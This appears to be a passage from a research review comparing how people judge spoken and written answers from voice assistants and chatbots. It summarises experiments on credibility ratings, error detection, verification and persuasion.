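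The wording of an answer was only weakly related to whether users questioned it. When a chatbot expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to accepting the answer. Confident wording had no detectable association with such requests and was linked to a slightly higher chance of a dispute. These are correlations, and chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would have checked anyway. Most answers also didn't make checking easy. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, though users may have seen more because some sites drop links when they export a conversation.

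Biswas and Lin did not look at response times, and Chen and colleagues did not look at what the follow-up messages said, but their combined figures allow a guess at how much checking a slow chatbot discourages. In every thousand comparable conversations, doubling the wait leads to 13 fewer second questions. If about a fifth of those would have questioned the answer, as in the chat logs, the delay prevents two or three checks per thousand conversations. That is very few compared with the hundreds of answers per thousand that people accept without comment, which suggests that cutting the wait would do little by itself to make users of text chatbots more careful.

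## Experiments that compare ratings of heard and read answers

To test whether people believe an answer more readily when they hear it, researchers have given the same words to different people, in speech or in writing, and asked how credible the words seem. The records from public chatbots cover only written answers, so they don't allow this comparison.

### Alexa against a search snippet

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, told 399 people in Germany that they would get results from either a new search engine or a new smart speaker. Each person received six answers. Two were about health, such as the dangers of e-cigarettes, two were about plain facts, such as the number of bones in the human body, and two were about what to do in a situation, such as meeting a wolf. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other contained false information, such as advice to feed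 the wolf. The search engine group read the answers as single search results, and the smart speaker group heard Alexa's voice read the same text. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 398 people.

Listeners rated the answers as more credible than readers did in both experiments (5.66 vs. 5.44 in the first and 5.75 vs. 5.54 in the second). The differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. But hearing the answers did not raise credibility equally for accurate and flawed ones.

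| | Accurate answers | Flawed answers | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment, heard | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

These figures follow from the researchers' statistical models. (The paper also gives plain averages, which differ slightly and seem to include a slip, since the average and spread for accurate answers in the first experiment are identical for readers and listeners.)

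Errors lowered ratings over a third less when answers were spoken than when they were written. Speech raised the ratings of accurate answers by about 0.1 points, which is not reliably different from zero, and those of flawed answers by about 0.3 points. This is roughly what one would expect, given that speech is transient.

The experiments can't fully distinguish a worse ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (a lower d′) from a greater willingness to believe answers in general (a lower c). Accurate answers already averaged close to 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so their ratings had less room to rise. A voice that made every answer equally more convincing could therefore seem to favour the flawed ones. This is a version of Higham and colleagues' objection to differences between average ratings. Whichever explanation is right, listeners believed the wrong answers more than readers did.

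Readers also had trouble spotting flawed answers, which they rated above 5 out of 7. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that a reader who rated one accurate and one flawed answer would rate the accurate one higher about 66% of the time, and a listener about 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

Gaiser and Utz found that errors mattered more to participants who cared less about the topic. They had expected the opposite, because people who cared would have more reason to look closely. They suggest that interested participants may have skimmed answers they thought they already knew. If so, the interest that often leads people to ask a question offers little protection against a wrong answer.

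### When nobody names the source

Gaiser and Utz also varied the source. Answers credited an official authority or public broadcaster, a less reputable source such as a lifestyle magazine or commercial website, or no source.

Listeners rated answers from less reputable sources 0.38 points lower than answers from reputable ones in the first experiment and 0.36 points lower in the second. The drop was slightly smaller for readers. Listeners rated answers without a source as highly as answers from a public authority, but readers in the first experiment rated them 0.31 points lower, the same drop they gave answers from less reputable sources.

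Only some of these results held up in the second experiment. Readers rated answers without a source almost as highly as answers with a reputable one (the paper reports averages of 5.58 and 5.60), and the overall test of whether sources matter differently to readers and listeners was not significant (p = .17). Listeners had rated the smart speaker as a whole above the search engine in the first experiment, but did not reliably do so in the second. The other main results were repeated, as listeners again gave higher ratings overall, took less notice of errors and did not mind a missing source.

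This gives companies an incentive not to name the unreliable websites their voice assistants take answers from, because the assistants would seem more credible without mentioning them. Gaiser and Utz recommend that smart speakers always name their source, or offer several answers and warn the user when they conflict.

A device with a screen could also show a link while it speaks. Kang and Rau (2025), in *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, tested how people of different ages react to this. They had 100 children aged 6 to 11, 100 adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 adults aged 66 to 79 use a voice assistant that a hidden person controlled. The assistant responded in seven forms that combined pictures, text and links. The younger adults trusted all of them. The older adults trusted pictures and text but were wary of links because they worried about scams. The children distrusted links largely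 because of their parents' warnings.

Adding a link is an obvious way to let people check an answer, but Kang and Rau found that it made some people trust the answer less, for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. They did not compare hearing with reading, so their results don't show whether a voice is more convincing.

Gaiser's doctoral thesis, defended in March 2026, reports that people find the same information more credible when they hear it, but this is not independent confirmation because Gaiser also ran the earlier experiments. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an announcement from IWM, the German research institute where Gaiser and Utz ran their experiments, Gaiser found that users like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question what they hear. The thesis also considers interactive tools that would help users verify an answer, but Gaiser warns that these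 depend on people using them "instead of simply accepting the initial spoken answer".

### Text that types itself

In Gaiser and Utz's study, listeners heard the answer from a conversational agent, while readers saw it in a search result, so both the delivery and the type of source differed. Anderl and colleagues separated these two differences by including a text chatbot alongside the encyclopedia page and the smart speaker. They ran one experiment with 556 people in June 2023 and another with 666 people in October 2023.

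Each flawed answer contained two to four errors. Some were false facts, and others were contradictions, like the one in the wolf answer, which a person could notice without knowing the subject. The researchers excluded the 94 people, about 7% of participants, who admitted looking up the answers during the experiment. Their share was similar in each group, so listeners were no less likely than readers to check.

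The table compares people's discernment with the three kinds of delivery.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against encyclopedia page | Voice worse (p < .001) | Voice worse (p = .008) |
| Voice against typing chatbot | Voice worse (p = .02) | No reliable difference (p = .67) |
| Typing chatbot against encyclopedia page | No reliable difference (p = .21) | Chatbot worse (p = .03) |

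Listeners did worse than readers of the page in both experiments, which agrees with Gaiser and Utz. People who watched the chatbot type did about as well as readers of the page in the first experiment, but about as badly as listeners in the second.

These results don't necessarily conflict. If the typing display makes people slightly worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones, one experiment could easily detect the effect and another miss it. But the second experiment included only four questions, after the researchers dropped two that had produced odd ratings. Participants had found the answers about wolves less credible than the others, and those who heard or watched the answers about bones had rated the accurate version slightly below the flawed one. The evidence that the typing display makes people miss errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that the voice does. Still, it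 suggests that sound is not the only cause, because people in the second experiment missed more errors with the typing display, even though they could reread the text.

Reputation does not seem to explain the results either. In the second experiment, removing the names and logos of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa for half of the participants made no detectable difference. Anderl and colleagues also cite Huschens and colleagues (2023), who found that people rated text equally credible on Wikipedia, on ChatGPT and on a plain interface when the conversational side of ChatGPT was less obvious. So people may respond more to seeing a question asked and an answer typed than to knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

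### Testing the explanations

Utz, who worked on both sets of experiments, attributes the credibility of spoken answers to people's trust in a conversation partner and to the transience of speech. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) make a similar distinction for podcasts and voice messages in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*. They argue that false claims in audio are both spoken and conversational, while most fact-checking systems are built for written claims.

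After the last answer, Anderl and colleagues asked participants about their experience to look for evidence on these explanations. Each cell in the table gives the averages for the first and second experiments, in that order.

| | Encyclopedia page | Typing chatbot | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of taking in the information (1–7) | 5.97, 5.90 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.61, 5.45 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 85.9, 72.8 | 85.1, 75.2 | 86.9, 77.5 |
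| Social presence (1–7) | 2.49, 2.56 | 3.72, 3.53 | 3.41, 3.26 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.24, 4.53 | 4.96, 4.99 | 4.60, 4.32 |

People who found the information easier to take in also found it more credible. The voice was the hardest to take in, so processing fluency can't explain why it was more convincing.

Whether speech is harder to process depends on what else the user has to do. In *Voice Assistant vs. Chatbot* (Rzepka, Berger and Hess, 2022), 116 people searched for information in a laboratory, and those who spoke to an assistant reported less mental effort than those who typed to a chatbot. These participants had to ask the questions themselves, which is usually less work by speaking than by typing, while Anderl and colleagues' participants only had to take in the answers. A voice assistant may therefore feel easy to use even though its answers are hard to follow.

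Listeners in the rating experiments missed more errors than readers did, although the difficulty of processing speech might also have made them more careful. Anderl and colleagues cite Song and Schwarz (2008), who found that misleading questions fool people less often when the questions are harder to process. Any such benefit for listeners was too small to make up for the other effects of speech.

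Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers, and slightly more on average, so the ratings don't support the idea that listeners try less. But the measure is crude because it covers everything a participant did. Listeners may have put their effort into keeping up with Alexa, and readers into comparing sentences.

Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, fits the results better. Participants felt it more when they watched the chatbot or the smart speaker than when they read the page, and those who felt it most also found the answers more credible. It could explain why the chatbot was more convincing than the page, but not why the voice was more convincing than the chatbot in the first experiment, because social presence was no higher for the voice than for the chatbot.

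The conversational agents kept most of their advantage over the page after the statistical model accounted for all the measured factors. The voice was harder to follow and less enjoyable than the chatbot, and both of these lowered its credibility. When the researchers adjusted for them, the voice's lead over the chatbot grew, and in the second experiment it went from undetectable to statistically significant. Something else about hearing an answer seems to make people believe it. The transience of speech is an obvious candidate, but the researchers did not measure it.

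These analyses are correlational, as Anderl and colleagues acknowledge. People who already believed the answers might well have concluded that an intelligent being gave them. The models also predicted how credible the answers seemed, not how well people told accurate answers from flawed ones. Anderl and colleagues suggest changing the possible causes directly, for instance by making the voice more mechanical or the text harder to read. Researchers could test the transience of speech in a similar way by showing written answers a phrase at a time, at the speed of speech, with each phrase vanishing as the next appears. If readers then missed as many errors as listeners, the cause would be the disappearing words rather than the voice.

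### Speech added to text on the screen

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of adding a voice to written answers. Their 2,165 American participants, aged 18 to 90, clicked a button to ask 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. All of them could read the answers, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice from Google read them aloud. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer on a four-step scale from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate".

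Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The coefficient for the voice in the researchers' model was 0.10, which implies that a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" about 38% of the time with the voice and 33% without it.

The effect of the voice is probably real, but much less certain than Cohn and colleagues report. They give it a standard error of 0.004, which puts it about 23 standard errors from zero. The same participants also rated the risk of relying on each answer and said whether they would check it, and for those questions the standard error for the voice was 0.03 or 0.04. A standard error as small as 0.004 is implausible with the same participants and design. If it were as large as for the other questions, the effect would be about three standard errors from zero, which is still statistically significant by the usual standards.

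Transience can't explain this result, because the text stayed on the screen. The result fits the social explanation, especially since participants also rated the system as more humanlike when it had a voice. But those who heard the voice got each answer through two channels and may have spent longer on it, which could also have affected their ratings.

The voice made people slightly more inclined to call an answer accurate, but the researchers found no effect on how trustworthy the system seemed overall, how risky it seemed to rely on an answer, or whether people said they would check it with other sources. What people say about checking may not match what they do. The voice had its smallest effect on ratings of answers about medication, where the increase was about half the average. The experiment did not compare accurate answers with flawed ones, so it doesn't show whether the voice changed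 people's ability to tell them apart.

Cohn and colleagues also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system". The wording did not affect how humanlike the system seemed or its overall accuracy ratings, but "I" raised the ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers. The pronoun therefore seems to be a weaker social cue than a voice.

### Experiments in which the voice had no advantage

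Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, found no reliable difference in credibility between hearing a false story and reading it. They gave 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna a story of the kind that spreads on the messaging service WhatsApp, such as a report that factories were making rice out of plastic, as text, audio or video. Participants rated the video 4.58 out of 7 for credibility, the audio 3.94 and the text 3.87. The video's rating was reliably higher than the other two.

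With 60 people in each group, this is weak evidence that audio has no effect. The difference of 0.07 points has a margin of error of about half a point, so it is compatible with an effect as large as the 0.3 points by which a voice raised ratings of flawed answers in Gaiser and Utz's experiments. When the researchers asked whether the story was real, 48% of those who heard it said yes, compared with 33% of those who read it. That gap is also too small to be reliable in groups of this size, but it is in the direction we would expect if hearing the story made people more likely to believe it.

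The recordings also differed from a voice assistant's answers. One was a slowed-down clip in which an Indian politician seemed to be drunk. Some listeners believed the story because they recognised the politician's voice, and others rejected it because the voice sounded wrong. A recording of a real person can be evidence of what that person said, whereas Alexa's voice is evidence only that the answer came from Alexa.

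Two experiments on product recommendations found that text worked better than speech. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive?*, had 450 people use a text assistant or one of two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation in writing. Participants found the text assistant more humanlike than either voice assistant, which was associated with better opinions of the brand and more interest in buying. Voice also made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them, because it took more mental effort. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people scenarios in which an assistant made a recommendation. Recommendations on a screen were the most persuasive, and people who heard a smart speaker were the most worried about security.

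These results complicate the social explanation, which depends on a voice making a machine seem more like a person. The older voices may have sounded so artificial that they reminded people they were dealing with a machine in a way that fluent text did not. Cohn and colleagues found the opposite with a later voice, but they compared text with a voice to text alone.

The results are weaker evidence about whether people believe factual answers. Someone hearing an advertisement knows that the seller wants something and may become more suspicious when listening takes effort, but someone who asks how to stop a nosebleed has no such reason for suspicion. Buying a product also depends partly on taste, which ratings of accuracy would not capture. So the experiments mainly show that a voice does not make every message more persuasive.

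### Small effects, paid listeners and older voices

Studies fairly consistently find that people believe factual answers from assistants more when the answers are spoken, but this evidence comes from few sources. Utz co-wrote both Gaiser and Utz's paper and Anderl and colleagues' paper, and the second team took its questions from the first. Four experiments from one institute are more convincing than one, but a flaw in the questions or a habit of the researchers could affect all four. Cohn and colleagues' experiment is independent, but it did not test whether people can spot errors.

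The effects are also small. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, the difference in discernment between the kinds of delivery accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second, after setting aside the other factors. The accuracy of the answers accounted for more, at 22% and 6%. For one user asking one question, the choice between hearing and reading will seldom matter. It could matter more for a company whose assistant answers millions of questions a day, if a small share of its answers are wrong and listeners accept slightly more of them. Ratings are not enough to estimate how many more they accept, because a person may rate an answer 5 out of 7 and still look it up, or rate it 4 and act on it.

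Most participants also didn't ask the questions themselves. Gaiser and Utz played recordings, and Anderl and colleagues showed videos of someone else asking. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in a real conversation, because users would feel more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being. Gaiser and Utz point out that people often do something else while listening to a smart speaker, so they may be less critical than participants who only listened.

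People would probably miss more errors at home for another reason. Participants had to judge each answer's credibility as soon as it ended, which strongly hinted that some answers were wrong, and people at home don't get that prompt. Participants also had a browser in front of them, which may be why listeners looked things up as often as readers did. Someone cooking with wet hands would have to stop and find a phone.

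On the other hand, real users can ask the assistant to repeat or explain an answer, which participants listening to a recording could not do. They also choose their own questions and may know more about the subject. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

The voices are dated too. Gaiser and Utz first submitted their paper in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Anderl and colleagues used Alexa's voice from 2023. Each experiment tested only one voice per language, though accent and manner can also affect ratings. In the London School of Economics' *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), Anuschka Schmitt, who studies AI and decision-making there, says that people are more likely to overestimate a system when its voice is natural and lifelike. Schmitt's team based this on earlier research and real uses of voice systems and did not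 run an experiment.

The effect of newer voices on trust depends on which explanation is right. If people believe spoken answers because of social presence, a more lifelike voice should make them even less critical. If the voice's unnatural sound made answers harder to follow, a clearer voice would make both right and wrong answers seem more credible. Speech would still be transient however good the voice became, but systems such as GPT-Live can listen while they talk, so users can interrupt with questions. Someone who hears that loud noises will keep a wolf from noticing them could ask how that is supposed to work, but only if they realized that something was wrong.

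## Experiments in which listeners accept, reject or act on an answer

In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, hearing an answer instead of reading it raised its credibility rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation. How many decisions this changes depends on how convinced people need to be before they act. If ratings follow a bell curve, and people act on every answer rated above the readers' average, readers act on half of the answers and listeners on about 60%. But if the threshold is low enough that readers already act on 93% of answers, listeners act on fewer than three percentage points more. A voice can therefore reliably raise ratings but hardly change behaviour, especially when people already accept almost every answer.

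A rating records a listener's impression and has no consequences for the listener, while a decision may depend on what the listener already knows and stands to lose. To find out whether listeners accept more wrong answers, researchers have to give them answers to accept or reject.

### Accepting or rejecting a spoken answer

González and colleagues had people accept or reject answers, with 15-cent rewards and penalties. The questions came from real Google searches, such as how many seasons the series *Marco Polo* has, and a program answered them from Wikipedia. Five groups of 75 people heard the answers in a synthetic voice, and two groups of 75 read them. Listeners had to play the whole answer before choosing, but could replay it as often as they liked.

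One group heard only the answer. A second also heard the program's confidence as a percentage. The others got both, plus the title of the Wikipedia article and some evidence, which was the sentence containing the answer, the whole passage around it or a one-sentence summary the researchers had written. The table gives the share of correct decisions and the median time per question, including the time spent listening.

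| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2%, 10.2 seconds | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1%, 9.4 seconds | Not tested |
| Confidence and summary | 71.3%, 24.4 seconds | Not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6%, 24.3 seconds | 74.7%, 10.4 seconds |
| Confidence and whole passage | 70.4%, 44.9 seconds | 77.6%, 16.1 seconds |

With one sentence of evidence, listeners did as well as readers. With the whole passage, readers made the right decision 7.2 points more often than listeners (p < .01). Readers did slightly better with the passage than with one sentence, though the gain was not statistically significant, while listeners did worse. This fits the idea that errors are harder to catch in speech because it is fleeting, and suggests that a short answer may avoid the problem. Nearly 65% of those who heard the passage thought the responses were too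 long, while over 85% of those who read it thought the length was right.

The spoken confidence score helped, but less than a sentence of evidence did. Listeners who heard only the score accepted 40% of wrong answers, and those who also heard a sentence of evidence accepted 34%. Because half of the answers were right, the acceptance rates for right answers can be calculated from these figures and the table, and were about 76% with the score alone and 85% with the sentence. The sentence therefore mostly improved listeners' discernment, raising d′ from about 0.97 to 1.46, and only slightly increased their tendency to accept answers. Readers of the same sentence had a d′ of about 1.36, so hearing it was no disadvantage.

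The other spoken explanations helped people recognise right answers but did not reliably reduce their acceptance of wrong ones, which was 40% with the score alone. Readers accepted 32% of wrong answers when given the sentence and 30% when given the passage.

Evidence that sounded relevant but wasn't accounted for 60 to 65% of errors. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37 percent confidence, adding that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. The evidence did not mention adoption. Since a wrong acceptance lost as much as a correct one gained, anyone who took the 37 percent at face value should have rejected the answer. Another 30 to 35% of errors came from evidence that repeated the words of the question. For example, users accepted that baseball's National League has 30 teams because a sentence stated that 30 teams play in the National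 League and the American League. People were misled on largely the same questions in every condition, which suggests that the content of an answer misled them more than the channel did.

No one in the experiment read an answer on its own or with only a confidence score. The results therefore don't show whether people accept a short, unexplained answer, the kind home voice assistants often give, more readily when they hear it than when they read it. That is the comparison most relevant to this report. The researchers also barred participants from looking anything up and took the questions from other people's searches.

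### Changing an answer on an assistant's advice

*Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) tested whether a voice makes people change their minds. The 163 participants took an online quiz of 20 multiple-choice questions, with 30 seconds for each. After each choice, an assistant commented and the participant could answer again. One group read the comments, another heard them in a robotic voice from Apple's computers, and a third heard them recorded by an actor.

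The assistant never confirmed a choice. It cast doubt on the answer or steered the participant towards another one, often with a true but misleading fact. When the question was how many rings are on the Olympic flag, it said that the rings represent the continents and that there are seven continents. (The flag has five rings.)

Participants changed 19% of their answers after reading the comments, 23% after hearing the robotic voice and 30% after hearing the human voice. Only the gap between the human voice and text was statistically significant, and its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 20 points. The difference between the robotic voice and text could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of text to 13 in favour of the voice. Even if the real differences were as large as the observed ones, an experiment of this size would detect them only about two-thirds of the time.

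The actor sometimes said "oh" or "uhm" to sound more human. Earlier experiments found that hesitations affect whether listeners believe a statement, but in this quiz people followed the hesitating voice most. The quiz did not test the hesitations separately, so the effect might have been even larger without them.

The quiz measured how willing people were to follow advice, so it can't show whether the voice made them worse at recognising bad advice. The researchers counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, and some of the advice was useful. They suggest that future experiments track changes from right to wrong. They also didn't ask about participants' first language, although the quiz was in English and almost half of those who gave a location were in the Netherlands. Some people may have struggled to follow the speech, which could have made them more or less likely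 to rely on it.

The result agrees with a 2010 experiment by Lee that Schreuter and colleagues cite, in which trivia quiz players followed a computer more when its voice sounded human than when it sounded robotic. If a voice persuades because it sounds human, older experiments with robotic-sounding assistants would understate the influence of today's more human-sounding voices.

### Recommendations and purchases

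In *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior*, Flavián, Akdim and Casaló showed or played a recommendation for a suitcase or a restaurant to 130 people in the United States who had used a voice assistant. People who heard the recommendation found it more credible, but the channel explained only about 3% of the variation in credibility. The channel's correlation with people's intentions was close to zero (0.07 for following the recommendation, 0.02 for buying and −0.05 for recommending the product to others).

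The researchers conclude that voice influences intentions indirectly, because people who found the recommendation credible were much more likely to say they would follow it. But if voice raised credibility and credibility raised intentions, intentions should also have risen at least slightly. Either the effect was too small to detect among 130 people, or something else about the voice cancelled it.

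In a second study, participants made actual choices, and voice recommendations influenced them more than written ones did. Choices are better evidence about behaviour than stated intentions, but in both studies the written version was an online customer review, so the source changed along with the channel. Readers could picture a customer who "bought a C. K. L suitcase", but listeners heard an assistant's synthetic voice say so and may have found the claim odd or taken the recommendation as the assistant's own.

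Voorveld and Araujo found that people said they were no more likely to follow an assistant's recommendation of a chocolate brand for a dinner party when it was spoken than when it was written. On a seven-point scale, the average likelihood was 4.63 for text on a phone, 4.47 for a voice on a phone and 3.97 for a smart speaker. Only the smart speaker differed reliably from text. People who heard the phone's voice were less aware that the recommendation was an attempt to persuade them (5.08 against 5.57 for text), but they were no more willing to follow it. The scenario was imaginary and the brand did not exist, so accepting the recommendation had no consequences for participants.

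People can also make better decisions about whether to follow an AI without getting better at judging its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice that an AI gives in several parts, which the paper calls "modalities" (the term has nothing to do with speech here). When participants saw only the overall advice, they followed the AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong in 61.8% of cases. With more detailed advice and explanations, that share rose to 66.9%. They had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The share rose because the AI was right 75% of the time, so following it more often led to more correct decisions.

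### Noticing what an assistant leaves out

Conversation can make people more critical as well. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater asked people how willing they would be to eat at a restaurant that did not disclose its hygiene grade. In the first experiment, run in 2017 with 1,811 people, some saw a page from the review site Yelp and others heard a phone call in which the restaurant declined to give the grade. Those who heard the call were much less willing to eat there and more likely to remember that the grade was missing. A pause before the refusal reduced willingness further.

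The researchers repeated this in 2019 with 905 people and Google Assistant, which said that the owner had decided not to report the grade. People became more wary both when they heard the exchange and when they read it as a chat, but slightly more when they heard it. In a third experiment, 801 people considered hiring a dog walker whose account had no customer references. The assistant and the screenshot gave the same reason for the missing references, and the people who heard it were again less willing to hire the walker than those who read it.

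This seems to contradict the finding that people overlook more flaws when a chatbot or an assistant speaks to them, but the tasks differ. Gurney and colleagues' assistant announced the omission in a separate sentence, which a listener can't skip as easily as a reader can skip a line on a crowded page. An error in an ordinary answer, such as the one about the wolf, is not announced. Speech may therefore draw attention to the assistant's warnings while making it harder to notice problems the assistant doesn't mention.

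People who heard the phone call and saw the Yelp page were less sceptical than those who only heard the call. A screen gives people more to check, but it may also distract them from the key sentence.

In the first experiment, the difference between an A and a C affected people more when they heard the grade than when they saw it, which would mean that hearing it made them more discerning. This effect did not recur in the second experiment, but that experiment compared only As with Bs. All three experiments asked people what they would do and did not track what they actually did. Participants could also replay the recording while they answered, which removes much of the disadvantage of speech.

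### Reasoning while listening

Listening may also change how people reason about an answer. *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* (Geipel and Keysar, 2023) found that people answered problems, from trivia questions to logical syllogisms, more intuitively when they heard them than when they read them. An intuitive answer is the one that comes to mind first, such as saying that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now in first. The pattern held across five experiments and in both English and Chinese.

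If listeners reason less analytically, they should be worse at catching a wrong answer that sounds right, such as the one about Saint Anthony. That would lower d′ even if they trusted spoken answers no more than written ones. But participants in these experiments solved problems themselves rather than judging a machine's solutions. González and colleagues' listeners did as well as readers when the evidence was short, so any disadvantage in reasoning was too small to detect there.

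Geipel and Keysar's finding concerns the channel, but research on speeded speech does test pace. In *Learning in Double Time*, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that students who watched recorded lectures at up to twice the normal speed did nearly as well on comprehension tests as students who watched at normal speed, and that scores fell at higher speeds. A voice assistant could therefore probably talk somewhat faster and still be understood. However, these tests mainly measure comprehension, so someone who perfectly understood a false answer would score full marks.

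Even at double speed, González and colleagues' long answers would take longer to hear than to read. They took about 36 seconds to play, and doubling the speed would cut that to about 18. The typical reader read the passage and made a decision in 16 seconds.

It is also unclear whether slowing down helps. González and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Fazio and Marsh whose title, *Slowing Presentation Speed Increases Illusions of Knowledge*, goes against the usual advice. They also cite Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), who found that people rely more on their prior beliefs when they have to respond quickly. Both findings can be true because the speed at which people receive information is different from the time they have to respond to it. A quick spoken answer sets no deadline, but people used to replying within a fraction of a second may feel that it does.

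Companies that advertise a fast voice assistant usually mean that there is only a short wait before it answers. None of this research varied that wait, so it only partly applies to fast spoken answers.

### Learning that an assistant is wrong

People who use an assistant every day might learn how far to trust it, and a single experiment would miss this learning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for it with text chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. For each student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned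 the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody learned the correct answers. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to talk to the chatbot or read a one-line hint. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so adopting the chatbot's answer always meant abandoning a correct one. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer in the final conversation.

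| The chatbot's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right (first two experiments) | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time (first two experiments) | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong (first two experiments) | 61% | 89% |
| Always right (third experiment) | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong (third experiment) | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback followed a chatbot less if it had misled them. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the chatbot that had been wrong was 10 points more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Students trusted the chatbot from the start, so feedback mainly gave them reasons to lose trust.

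In the second experiment, ratings again changed while behaviour didn't. Students without feedback rated the chatbot as wrong more often when it had always been wrong (4.0 out of 7) than when it had always been right (3.0), but they still took its advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were too weakly aware of the errors for this to affect their decisions. Alternatively, students may have judged the chatbot afterwards by how often they had ended up agreeing with it.

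Reasons helped students judge the chatbot's claims to some extent. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback came to agree with the chatbot 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, compared with 25% and 32% for the one-line hint. Conversation made students much easier to persuade, but it also gave them something to judge the claim by, much as a sentence of evidence helped González and colleagues' listeners. This comparison was exploratory and covered questions on which students already had firm views. On the questions they were least sure of, the chatbot was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

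The chatbot was also unusually persistent because the researchers had instructed it to defend false answers. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake might concede when challenged. Participants in these experiments did not hear a voice, but there is little reason to think that listeners would learn better without feedback. Voice assistants give people uneven feedback, since users find out at once if the assistant plays the wrong song but may never find out that it gave the wrong date for a battle.

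In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser, who sometimes missed an invalid choice. The adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Even so, people had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake.

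The paper also reports that "modality" had no effect, but it uses the word to mean how the AI took part (not at all, at the adviser's request or automatically). Participants read screenshots and messages, so the result isn't evidence about voice and text. The experiment also couldn't rule out small effects. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.25, which would explain about 6% of the variation in ratings. The difference between listeners and readers in Gaiser and Utz's experiments was about half as large, measured by f, and a study like Kim and colleagues' would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

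### Who checks

Users can also get feedback without a researcher, by looking an answer up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animal has killed the most people, and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking people whether they checked.

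Even when they could search the web, people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some people checked whatever the chatbot said and others never checked. Similarly, in the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, challenges to answers clustered in certain conversations. Most checking is therefore not directed at the answers most likely to be wrong.

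Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style. They agreed with it more often when it was wrong, but did not trust it more in every case. A friendly voice might have a similar effect, though the experiment used only text. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted another AI system got more answers right, while those who searched the web did not. This doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better tool, because participants chose whether and where to check.

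People who never check answers, even with a browser already open, are unlikely to start when a smart speaker gives the answer. A voice assistant could most change the behaviour of people who always check.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the experiments described so far varied speed, voice and accuracy together, but the literature is spread across several fields, so one that did may exist. The table shows how the closest ones fall short.

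| Experiment | Compared heard with read | Varied speed | Included right and wrong answers | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Decisions |
| Schreuter and colleagues | Yes | No | Comments varied in usefulness | Changed answers |
| Gaiser and Utz | Yes | No | Yes | Ratings |
| Maslych and colleagues | No, speech only | Wait | No | Ratings |
| Tan and colleagues | No, text only | Wait | No | Ratings |
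| Park and colleagues | No | Wait | Yes | Decisions |

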